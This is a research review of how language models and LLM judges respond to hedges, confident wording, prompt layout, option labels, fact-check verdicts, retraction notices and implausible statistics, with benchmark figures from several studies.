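*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test this. The researchers took answers to factual questions and made two further versions of each, one with a confident phrase such as "I am certain" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". Five model judges saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether the answer was correct. The table shows how often they accepted 844 correct answers that GPT-4 had written:

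| Judge | No phrase | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 90% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 74% |

Hedges also made most judges reject more incorrect answers, so these judges had become more likely to say "incorrect" regardless of content. Confident phrases had a smaller effect, which was also usually negative.

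The phrases hardly affected people's accuracy. Nine people judged 100 of the answers, with three people assigned to each version. They were right 87.3% of the time with no phrase, 87.3% with a confident phrase and 87.0% with a hedge. A sample of this size could miss a difference of a few points, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's 19 points.

The people in this test could see the reference answer, which may be why the wording didn't matter. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which hedged wording lowered people's trust and confident wording raised it, even when the answer was wrong.

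EMBER also includes pairs of answers to an instruction, one correct and one incorrect, with no reference answer. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 93% of the time when neither had a hedge or confident wording. The figure fell to 88% when only the correct answer had a hedge and rose to 96% when only the incorrect one did.

The effect was much larger when the judge compared two models' answers, both of which could be right. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 59% of the time, but only 23% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. A leaderboard based on this judge would have ranked the stronger model below the weaker one because of the hedges.

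### Confident claims and newer models

Later tests suggest the problem has continued. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), model judges gave hedged interview answers an average score of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. Every model tested favoured confident answers. Three methods for reducing the gap had mixed success, and some models kept or increased their bias.

Confident wording can also make a wrong claim more persuasive. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) chose 300 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven trial runs. Ni then added a note naming a wrong option, worded either assertively ("The answer is B") or with a hedge ("I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure"). The error rate was 10 to 27 percentage points higher with the assertive wording than with the hedged wording, depending on what else the note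 contained.

A model that reacts more to "the answer is B" than to "probably B" is interpreting the hedge correctly. The problem is that either note could so easily overturn an answer the model reached reliably without it. Qwen3.5-27B may be unusually easy to sway. Ni cites another study in which a note from a "verified source" changed 45% of Qwen's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

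Asking for verification may not remove the effect of confident wording. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested several models on questions with African-language content, using prompts that named one of the options. Asking for verification reduced how often the models chose the named option from 54% to 27% of trials when the wording was not assertive, but only from 75% to 67% when it was. These averages cover only three families of prompts, and other wordings might give different results.

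### When it is fair to penalise a hedge

Whether a judge should mark down a hedge depends on the judge's task. EMBER's judges of factual answers only had to check whether an answer matched the reference, so a hedge that didn't change the answer should not have affected their verdict.

Some of EMBER's hedges arguably altered the answer. "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" are close to refusals, while "seems unlikely" and "not be entirely accurate" can contradict the answer they accompany. These four phrases made up about a quarter of the hedges, so they might account for much of GPT-4o's 19-point drop, but not for Llama 3 8B's 47-point drop. Human judges accepted nearly as many correct answers with hedges as without, which suggests that the phrases rarely made the answer unclear.

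A judge that has no reference answer and can't check an answer itself should treat a hedge as evidence of error if the writer's hedged answers are wrong more often than its other answers. Models' hedges often don't meet that condition. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto found in preliminary experiments that it was hard to make models use hedges accurately. EMBER's hedges, like the labels in most label-swap tests, were unrelated to whether the answers were correct, but the judges had no way to detect this.

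A judge can also have the task of rewarding honesty about uncertainty. One standard method, the Brier score, penalises the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Subtracting this penalty from 1 gives:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average if right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
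| 95% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

Under this rule, hedging slightly lowers the score of a correct answer and greatly raises the score of an incorrect one. A writer who is right 60% of the time therefore scores best by reporting 60% confidence. If the judge instead penalizes hedging whether or not the answer is correct, the same writer scores better by claiming to be certain.

A penalty is also fair when the doubt is unwarranted. One of EMBER's answers converts 5 seconds to milliseconds and adds "but I'm not completely certain". Even if the conversion were right, a teacher could reasonably take off marks for poor communication, but not for a wrong answer.

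### Prompt layout and the scoring method

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much a prompt's layout alone can affect accuracy. They varied features such as capital letters, spacing, and whether a colon or a line break followed a word like "Passage". For each of 53 tasks, they calculated the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts.

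When researchers tried ten layouts per task, the median spread between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest spread for Llama 2 13B was 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. Layout could also change which model did better. When one of two Llama 2 models led by at least 2 points with one layout, there was about a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points with a different layout. Because the spread compares extremes, it exaggerates the difference between two typical layouts and grows as researchers try more of them.

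Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring method. One common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers and counts the most probable one as its choice, without looking at the model's reply. Sclar and colleagues used this method for their main results. Other methods search the reply for an answer in an exact format. Both approaches can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in different words.

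Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another model read each reply and compared it with the correct answer. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, as the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A carefully written program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions was about as stable, so a model judge isn't essential.

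The two studies are not directly comparable because Hua and colleagues used newer models and mostly reworded the instructions, while Sclar and colleagues changed punctuation and spacing. An average can also stay stable while individual answers change. When people checked the replies to 300 questions, correctness was the same for all 12 prompts in only 73% of cases. In the other 27%, rewording the prompt changed whether the answer was right. On a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%.

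Better scoring can't help much when a question has no correct answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites evidence that wording and the order of options can strongly affect how models answer surveys about values and politics. It compares such questions with objective ones to separate general noise from instability specific to opinions.

The position of markup in a prompt can also change how strongly it affects answers. In Ni's experiment, the model almost never erred on the chosen questions without a note. A short note naming a wrong answer raised the error rate to 11% when it was in the system prompt and 22% when it came after the options. When the note included a persuasive false argument, the error rate was higher if the note came just before the question (67%) than if it came after the options (40%). Moving the note from the end of the system prompt to the start of the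 user's message, which hardly changes its position, changed the error rate by only a few percentage points. A researcher who puts one label at the top of a prompt and another at the bottom could therefore mistake an effect of position for an effect of the label.

### Changed answers behind an unchanged score

Satla and Nagaraj studied how labels and layout affected the answers of 59 versions of language models. They began with choices where no option was better than the others. The prompt listed four labels, such as ZK, MP, RV and QT, said that they were arbitrary and asked the model to pick one. One Cohere model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, wherever it appeared in the list. Grok 3 picked the first option all 50 times, whatever its label.

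Choices were clearly uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests, including 55% of those with arbitrary labels and 78% of those with familiar words. Position also affected choices. Of 711 tests, 266 showed a preference for the first option and 211 a tendency to avoid it. None of these choices was a mistake, since the prompt allowed any option.

The researchers then gave 41 versions 60 reasoning questions, most of which had a correct answer. Each version answered every question four times:

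1. with the original options;
2. with the labels moved along by one, so that the text under A was now under B, while the order of the texts stayed the same;
3. with the last option moved to the front, keeping its label;
4. with the original prompt again, unchanged.

They compared the text of the chosen options, so a move from A to B after relabelling didn't count as a change if both letters stood for the same answer. They then subtracted the share of answers that changed on the exact repeat. The table shows what was left, in percentage points, with plausible ranges in brackets:

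| Group of models | Extra changes after relabelling | Extra changes after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| 18 older versions at temperature 0, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 | 6.7 (4.6 to 8.8) | 8.2 (5.7 to 10.7) |
| 10 versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 at temperature 0 | 11.8 (7.2 to 17.2) | 16.6 (11.8 to 21.4) |
| 13 versions with no temperature setting, such as o3 and GPT-5.6 | 0.7 (0.0 to 1.5) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.2) |

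The last group was almost unaffected. Temperature may not be the reason, because the groups also contain different models. Some models in the last group, such as o3, work through a problem at length before answering, which might protect them. The study used only one relabelling and one reordering, so other arrangements could have larger or smaller effects.

GPT-4o shows how a total score can hide these changes. It got 39 of the 50 objective questions right both before and after relabelling. Of the 11 answers that changed, five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. The change in accuracy is simply:

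change in accuracy = share of answers that become right − share that become wrong

For GPT-4o both shares were 10%, so the change was zero. It answered only 31 of the 50 questions correctly in all three arrangements. Satla and Nagaraj picked GPT-4o as an illustration after seeing the results, but other models showed the same pattern. When they reordered the options for the ten GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 versions, 113 of 500 answers changed, compared with 26 when they repeated the test unchanged. Of the 113, 48 became right and 33 became wrong, so accuracy rose by only 3 points even though 23% of the answers had changed.

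### How large a label effect must be

These results mean that label-swap tests need a stricter control than an exact repeat. Suppose that swapping the labels "human" and "AI" changes 10% more verdicts than an exact repeat does. In some models, shifting the letters A to E by one place changes about as many answers, so the experimenter couldn't tell whether the judge responded to authorship or would have reacted to any change in the prompt. Also running a meaningless swap, such as "Text K" for "Text M", would help to separate the two explanations. That run has to use the same model and task, since the table shows that the amount of noise can differ more than tenfold between groups of models.

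*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of 12 biases in model judges, treats a verdict that changes after an irrelevant edit as a sign of bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, object that the judge may simply be bad at the task, so they measure bias only on cases it got right before the edit. One of their tests adds a word such as "undoubtedly" to a false answer. Their method separates bias from lack of ability but not from chance, because a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts will sometimes get a case right the first time and wrong the second even without an edit.

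The direction of the changes also helps distinguish bias from random changes, which tend to go both ways. In EMBER's pairs, when both answers had a hedge, Llama 3 8B changed 22% of its verdicts, with 10% becoming wrong and 12% becoming right. When only the correct answer had a hedge, it changed 31%, and nearly all of those became wrong. Only the second result shows that the judge was biased against hedges, though the first alone would suggest that hedges strongly affected it.

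### Changed ratings and changed decisions

A label can also change a rating without changing what the model does. Satla and Nagaraj gave models a proposed answer and told them that they had written it themselves, that another assistant had, or that the author was unknown. Averaged over 40 versions, the models rated the same text 0.105 points more reliable on a scale from 1 to 7 when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another assistant's. Ratings for text by an unknown author were roughly midway between the two.

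In a separate task, the models could keep a proposed answer or replace it. In the closely matched comparison, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, across about 2,100 replies. The errors may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the labels. On the 60 reasoning questions, which left more room for mistakes, correction rates under the two labels still differed by only 0.1, 1.5 and 0.2 percentage points in the three groups of models, and each difference could easily be due to chance.

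Satla and Nagaraj suggest two explanations. The label may affect only the number that a model reports, or it may also affect the decision, but only when the evidence is weak. Repeating the test with errors of varying difficulty could show which is right. Even if the first is right, a shift of 0.1 points could still matter for texts near a pass mark.

In the study's third part, the models navigated a map by choosing one location after another, and bad advice changed their decisions. One location had a reward of 1 and another 0.7. Some prompts suggested a route to the better location, some suggested a route to the worse one, and some suggested none.

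In the larger experiment, with 96 maps, most of the gap between good and bad advice came from the benefit of the good advice. With no advice and no view of the whole map, three models reached the better location only 13% to 20% of the time. Good advice raised this to between 93% and 100%, while bad advice lowered it by about 9 points in two models and had no clear effect in the third. In an earlier version with only two maps, models succeeded 79% of the time with good advice and 4% with bad advice. Those figures alone seem to show that bad advice was very harmful, because that version had no runs without advice for comparison.

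The evidence of deference is clearest in runs where the prompt listed every connection and reward, so the model could have worked out the best route itself. Bad advice still lowered the success rate of Cohere's Command A from 71% to 52% and that of GPT-4.1-mini from 80% to 66%. The models had enough moves to follow the whole bad route and still reach the better location. Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs ended early because its replies were too long, so its results are weak evidence.

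The bad route lowered success by 45 points for Command A and 34 for GPT-4.1-mini on maps where its first step differed from that of a good route. On maps where the two routes began the same way, it raised success by 7 points for both models, perhaps because its first few steps were correct.

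## What models do with and without a fact-check or retraction notice

Fact-checks and retraction notices usually deserve more weight than a label naming an author, because they come from people who have investigated the claim or paper. But many false claims and faulty papers circulate without them. Comparing how models perform with and without these verdicts helps show how much the models rely on them.

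### Evidence that already contains the verdict

Automatic fact-checking systems typically search the web for a claim and predict a verdict from the results. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) tested whether such systems compare the claim with the evidence. They took claims that the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had rated, and used snippets from the top ten Google results as evidence, excluding results from the site that had rated the claim. They trained three kinds of model on the claim alone, the evidence alone, or both.

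BERT, the most advanced of the three models, chose the right one of PolitiFact's six ratings 35% of the time when given only the evidence, 29% when given both the claim and the evidence, and 28% when given only the claim. On Snopes claims, both together worked slightly better than the evidence alone (56% against 53%). Evidence alone should not be enough to tell whether a claim is true. Hansen and colleagues point out that a search might return the same evidence for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat", so a system that ignores the claim would have to get one of them wrong.

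Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, identified leaked evidence as a likely explanation. Leaked evidence is material that already contains or depends on a human fact-checker's verdict. For one claim in the dataset, that Google Earth had found an SOS from a woman stranded on a desert island, the evidence included a snippet from another fact-checking site with the words "The story is a hoax". Leaks also came from ordinary sites that had repeated a fact-checker's conclusion, such as a Pinterest page that mentioned "fake news reports" in the evidence for a claim about a country singer's will.

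Glockner and colleagues searched MultiFC, the dataset that Hansen and colleagues had used, for fact-checkers' web addresses and telltale phrases. They found apparent leaks for 70% of its 16,244 false or misleading claims. They then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32, so the full share is probably above 75%.

A BERT model trained on PolitiFact claims and their evidence got 59% of the ratings right when the evidence contained a leak and 26% when it didn't. Because claims with leaks might have been easier for other reasons, Glockner and colleagues also tested the same claims with leaked and unleaked evidence, and confirmed that leaks raised accuracy.

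Leaks are hard to avoid because evidence against a false claim often doesn't exist until a fact-checker writes it. Before someone claimed that COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks, nobody had published a statement that they wouldn't. In a sample of 75 false claims, fact-checkers refuted only 20 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. They refuted 49 by tracing the claim to its source and showing, for example, that the source was satire or that the claim misread it.

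Filters can remove many leaks, meaning existing fact-checks that turn up in a system's evidence. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, trained one that sorted full articles into credible reports, unreliable reports and fact-checks with 94% accuracy. Finding an existing fact-check helps someone who wants to know whether a rumour is true, but researchers can't learn how a system would handle a new rumour from a test full of leaks.

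### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's ratings

The same problem affects tests of more recent models. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate about 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, which runs from "true" to "pants on fire". Some models could search the web. In a second condition, every model also received six summaries of PolitiFact articles, which a program had picked for their similarity to the claim. The table shows how often the ratings of some of the models matched PolitiFact's:

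| Model | From memory | With web search | With summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
| o1 | 42% | not tested | 87% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | not tested | 85% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | not tested | 41% | not tested |

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and for 98% of claims the six summaries included the one about that claim. A model could therefore do well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. The results show that most of the models could look up a verdict, but not that they could reach one by weighing the facts in the article.

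The result for web search is ambiguous in the same way, because GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim in 46% of its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never cited a web page, which may explain why searching didn't help it.

The summaries also gave each article's main conclusion, so removing only the bracketed verdict would not fully separate looking up an answer from judging the claim. A better test would remove both the verdict and the conclusion but keep the facts. A label-swap test could add a wrong verdict to the same facts and measure how many ratings changed. The existing experiment could not count deference as an error because the verdicts in the prompt were also the answer key. If PolitiFact had made a mistake, a model that copied it would have scored better than one that rated the claim correctly.

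The models' low scores from memory may not reflect poor judgment. Many political claims concern a vote or a statistic that a reader has to look up. The scale is also partly a matter of style, since "pants on fire" is for claims that are both false and ridiculous. Even with both search and summaries, GPT-4o gave this rating to only 64% of the claims PolitiFact had rated that way, although it matched PolitiFact on at least 93% of the claims in every other category. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right almost 70% of the time when choosing only between true and false.

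The few claims without a matching summary are closer to new rumours. The prompt told the models to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but the models often gave a rating anyway. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that enforces this rule with a separate program, which changes a "supported" verdict to "not enough information" unless the model also reports that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.

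### How a truth label changes the tone

A fact-checker's verdict can also affect how a model presents a claim. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) gave four small models 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines from fact-checking sites. They asked each model to imagine it could feel emotions and to rate its reaction on six scales, such as happy to unhappy and fearless to fearful. Each model rated every headline once without a label and once, in a separate conversation, with a label marking it as confirmed false or confirmed true.

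| Headlines | Positive ratings without a label | Positive ratings with the label | Negative ratings without a label | Negative ratings with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 15% | 68% | 57% | 13% |
| True | 27% | 30% | 41% | 44% |

Three of the models became much more positive about headlines labelled false, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano changed less, and its mood ratings became more negative. The prompts with labels also asked the models to reflect on their response in light of the label. That instruction alone probably didn't cause the shift, because the prompts for true headlines also included it, and the ratings for those headlines barely changed.

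A model can change its tone without deferring to the label. Many false headlines are alarming, such as one about a retired MI5 agent who confessed to assassinating Princess Diana, and learning that such a story is false is a good reason to be less alarmed. The "confirmed true" label made little difference, perhaps because the models reacted to unlabelled headlines, including the false ones, as though they were true. But the ratings measure tone, not belief, and a model could recognise that a story is false and still describe it as upsetting. AlDahoul and colleagues also never put a "false" label on a true headline, so their experiment can't show whether the models would have accepted a wrong label.

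### Retracted papers without their notices

The original text of a retracted paper often remains available without a notice. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) collected 217 retracted or seriously questioned papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. They asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

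The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. According to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, the model called a claim false in only 1% of cases. Some positive answers may have been correct, because a retracted paper can make a claim that other research supports. But at least one claim had been known to be false for more than a decade.

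GPT-4o mini might have had information about the retractions and left it out, since the prompts asked about quality. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three openly available models directly whether papers had been retracted. Without web access, the models received the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B classified 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%.

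The models had learned about a few of the retractions. All three identified the same 14 papers as retracted, but if their answers had been unrelated, they would be expected to agree on fewer than one. Their explanations were usually vague or wrong. When they denied that a paper had been retracted, they often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in its title or abstract.

False alarms were rare. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 papers in eight journals, almost all of which were sound. When the models saw only the title and abstract, they wrongly reported a retraction 28 times in almost 49,000 usable answers. With the full text, they did so 55 times in about as many answers.

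A model's report that a paper has been retracted seems a good reason to check the journal's website, though Thelwall suggests that readers can safely ignore such reports. Given titles and abstracts, the models output "yes" for 15% of the retracted papers and 0.06% of the sound ones, so a "yes" was over 200 times as common for a retracted paper. The ratio would be lower for obscure papers, but checking still seems worthwhile. A "no" is very weak evidence that a paper is sound, because the models also output "no" for 85% of the retracted papers.

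False alarms become more common when the model has a cue that a paper may be retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on 132 publications. These included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, who has an exceptional number of retractions, and papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers but only about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. The chatbots were probably relying on the author's reputation, a clue that Thelwall's prompts left out.

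### Could a careful reader have seen the fault?

These studies would be strong evidence of poor judgment only if the faults were visible in the text the models were given. An abstract rarely reveals invented data, and many retractions have nothing to do with the findings. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used language models to sort 16,663 retraction notices by reason and classified only 1,540, or 9%, as fraud. The other reasons included honest errors, plagiarism, authorship disputes and publisher mistakes. The tests on titles and abstracts therefore mostly measure whether a model remembers a retraction. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that a system can't give retracted work less weight if the material it receives doesn't mention the retraction.

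Giving a model the full text of a paper helps it find only some kinds of fault. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) builds a test from papers that their authors withdrew because of critical errors, but leaves out those whose problem a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports that when researchers planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, models found seven.

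A model that finds real errors may also report many that don't exist. Thelwall gave the three models the full text of published papers and asked whether the methods contained any "clear errors", telling them not to mention errors they were unsure about. GPT OSS reported errors in 58% to 95% of papers, depending on the journal, and Gemma reported them in at least 97% of papers in every journal. Thelwall checked the claims for 30 papers and found only two plausible problems. The other claims were either wrong or about trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point.

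Thelwall did not run this test on retracted papers, so the test can't show whether the models report errors in faulty papers more often than in sound ones. But even if Gemma had reported errors in every faulty paper, it would have done so at most about 3% more often than for sound papers. A retraction notice would be far more informative than this kind of content assessment, so a model would be right to follow the notice.

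### When the notice is in view

Models usually recognise a retraction notice when asked about it. Thelwall's large set of papers accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. When given the full text, the three models correctly reported the retraction in eight of their nine answers about these papers.

Models may not mention a retraction notice unless asked. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the blogger aarontay uploaded a paper with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages and asked OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a summary. Neither warned that the paper had been retracted. The software that extracts text from the file may have missed the stamp, or the models may have received it and treated it as irrelevant to a summary. The research tool Undermind gave a warning when the title it received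 included "RETRACTED", but it had missed another retraction when the word was absent. This was an informal test with very few papers.

Tools with web access could look for the notice themselves. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, giving the titles without the word "retracted". Each tool had to survey the topic, recommend papers, summarise the retracted paper, say whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 handled all five tasks correctly for eight papers and Claude for seven, while three tools designed for research did not handle all five correctly for any paper. Under the strict scoring, an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

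A model can also react too strongly to a withdrawal. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten openly available models problems in which they had to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. At first, candidate B had priority, and the models chose correctly every time. The researchers then withdrew the statement about priority and asked again.

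When another candidate had the highest score, the models switched correctly 93% of the time. When B had the highest score anyway, they should have kept their answer, but did so only 47% of the time. Asking for a brief explanation before the answer raised this to 75%. Some explanations show that the model had excluded B altogether, apparently treating its loss of priority as disqualification.

The models also did worse at keeping correct answers in two sets of logic problems, though not in a set of stories about changing situations. This may be partly because asking a second time can suggest that the first answer was wrong. The errors still matter for real retractions. If a journal withdraws one of five studies that support a treatment, the other four may still be good evidence for it, and a model that rejects the treatment is acting as if the notice showed that the treatment doesn't work.

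None of these studies compares the same faulty papers with and without their notices. A useful test would give models the full text of faulty and sound papers, add a retraction notice to half of each group, and ask about a specific finding. If the models rejected the finding as often in sound papers with a notice as in faulty papers with one, even when the text clearly supported it, they would be deferring to the notice instead of judging the content.

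### What a missing flag implies

Flags can also change how people judge unflagged items, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarises early experiments in which "disputed" or "false" labels made people less likely to believe and share the false headlines that carried them, but more likely to believe and share false headlines without a label. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), this happens because people assume that an unlabelled item has passed a fact-check. Labelling some accurate headlines "true" reduced the effect, since a missing label no longer suggested that a headline had passed. Explaining the labelling policy did not remove the effect, as Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) note in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes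 Face Evaluation*.

The extra trust is reasonable if moderators check everything. In the invented example at the start, only 20% of the untagged claims were false. Suppose the same moderators check only a tenth of the claims, picked at random. They would tag 80 of 1,000 false claims and 20 of 1,000 true ones, leaving 920 false and 980 true claims untagged. An untagged claim would then be false 48% of the time, compared with 50% for all claims, so the missing tag would be almost no evidence that the claim is true.

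Researchers do not appear to have tested language models for the implied truth effect, which requires flags on other items. AlDahoul and colleagues showed each headline in a separate conversation, so no unlabelled headline appeared beside a labelled one. The models Thelwall tested came closer to showing the effect when they said a paper had not been retracted because its abstract didn't mention a retraction, but they also judged one paper at a time.

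An experimenter could give a model a list of ten headlines and ask how likely each is to be true, first with no flags and then with "false" flags on three of them. If the ratings of the other seven rose, that would be the implied truth effect. In further runs, the experimenter could tell the model that moderators had checked all ten headlines, or only the three they flagged. The ratings of the other seven should rise in the first case and stay about the same in the second.

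## Whether models use and report their own assessment

A model that follows a wrong label may lack the skill to find faults in the content, or it may have that skill and need to apply it. Experimenters can tell which is true by testing the model on the content alone and then on the same content alongside other signals, such as the label.

### Four sources and an impossible statistic

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran this kind of test on six models. They gave each model an invented workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number and a manager asked for the model's best estimate. In one scenario, an investment firm wanted to know what percentage of customers a company keeps. A senior partner, a bank, one of the company's customers and the firm's analyst each gave a figure. The other scenarios were about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence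 of a disease.

The researchers wrote the analyst's message in six ways. The simplest gave only a number. Another described a plausible method, using 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, and gave an estimate of 75% with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78%. A third kept the method but narrowed the interval to 74.97–75.03%. The remaining versions left out the statistics or replaced the method with jargon that didn't suit the task.

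The narrow interval is impossible with so few accounts. The usual formula gives a margin on each side of:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times too narrow, and getting one that narrow would require about 8 million accounts.

In the advertising scenario, the impossible number was a p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. The analyst compared two groups of seven regions. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions like this, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. In the disease scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two sets of measurements. Pradhan and Goley estimate that measurement error limits this correlation to about 0.75, but they mention published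 values of up to 0.87. Since 0.75 therefore can't be a strict limit, 0.97 is better described as very implausible than impossible.

They measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

index = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus)

The focal value is the analyst's figure, and the consensus is the average of the other sources' figures. The index is 0 for a model that ignores the analyst and 1 for a model that adopts the analyst's figure. In one chat, the analyst said 49% and the others said 85%, 82% and 80%, for a consensus of 82.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52% to 55%. An estimate of 55% gives an index of (55 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3), or 0.82. Weighting all four sources equally would have given an estimate of 74% and an index of 0.25.

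### The same claim alone and in a chat

For comparison, the researchers showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to review the claim for statistical issues. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. The table shows these rates beside the average index when the analyst disagreed with everyone else in the chat:

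| Model | Found interval flaw alone | Found p-value flaw alone | Found correlation flaw alone | Index with valid statistics | Index with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 97% | 0% | 75% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
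| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Most of the analyst's influence came from describing a plausible method. A bare number had little influence, and unsuitable jargon had only slightly more. Adding valid statistics to the plausible method increased the analyst's influence, and adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. For example, if valid statistics raised the index from 0.50 to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57. A careful reader would give the impossible statistics no weight, and might trust the analyst less for reporting them.

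The 74% is an average over scenarios with very different results. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence. In the customer scenario, the share for Claude Opus 4.5 was 60% with a method but no statistics, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. These three models gave the impossible interval almost no credit, so they made some use of their own assessment where the flaw was easiest to see.

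The advertising scenario is poor evidence that models fail to use an ability they have, because they rarely found the flaw even when they saw the claim alone. The disease scenario is the best evidence. Five of the six models usually noticed the implausible correlation when they saw it on its own, but in the chat all six gave the analyst more influence when the correlation was 0.97 than when it was an ordinary 0.71. For Opus 4.5, the analyst's share rose from 75% to 84%.

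The analyst's precise figures might have anchored the models' estimates even if the models didn't trust the analyst. To check this, the researchers asked the models which source was most credible, without requesting an estimate. The models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics and 7% to 36% of the time when the analyst gave only a number, so anchoring can't be the main explanation.

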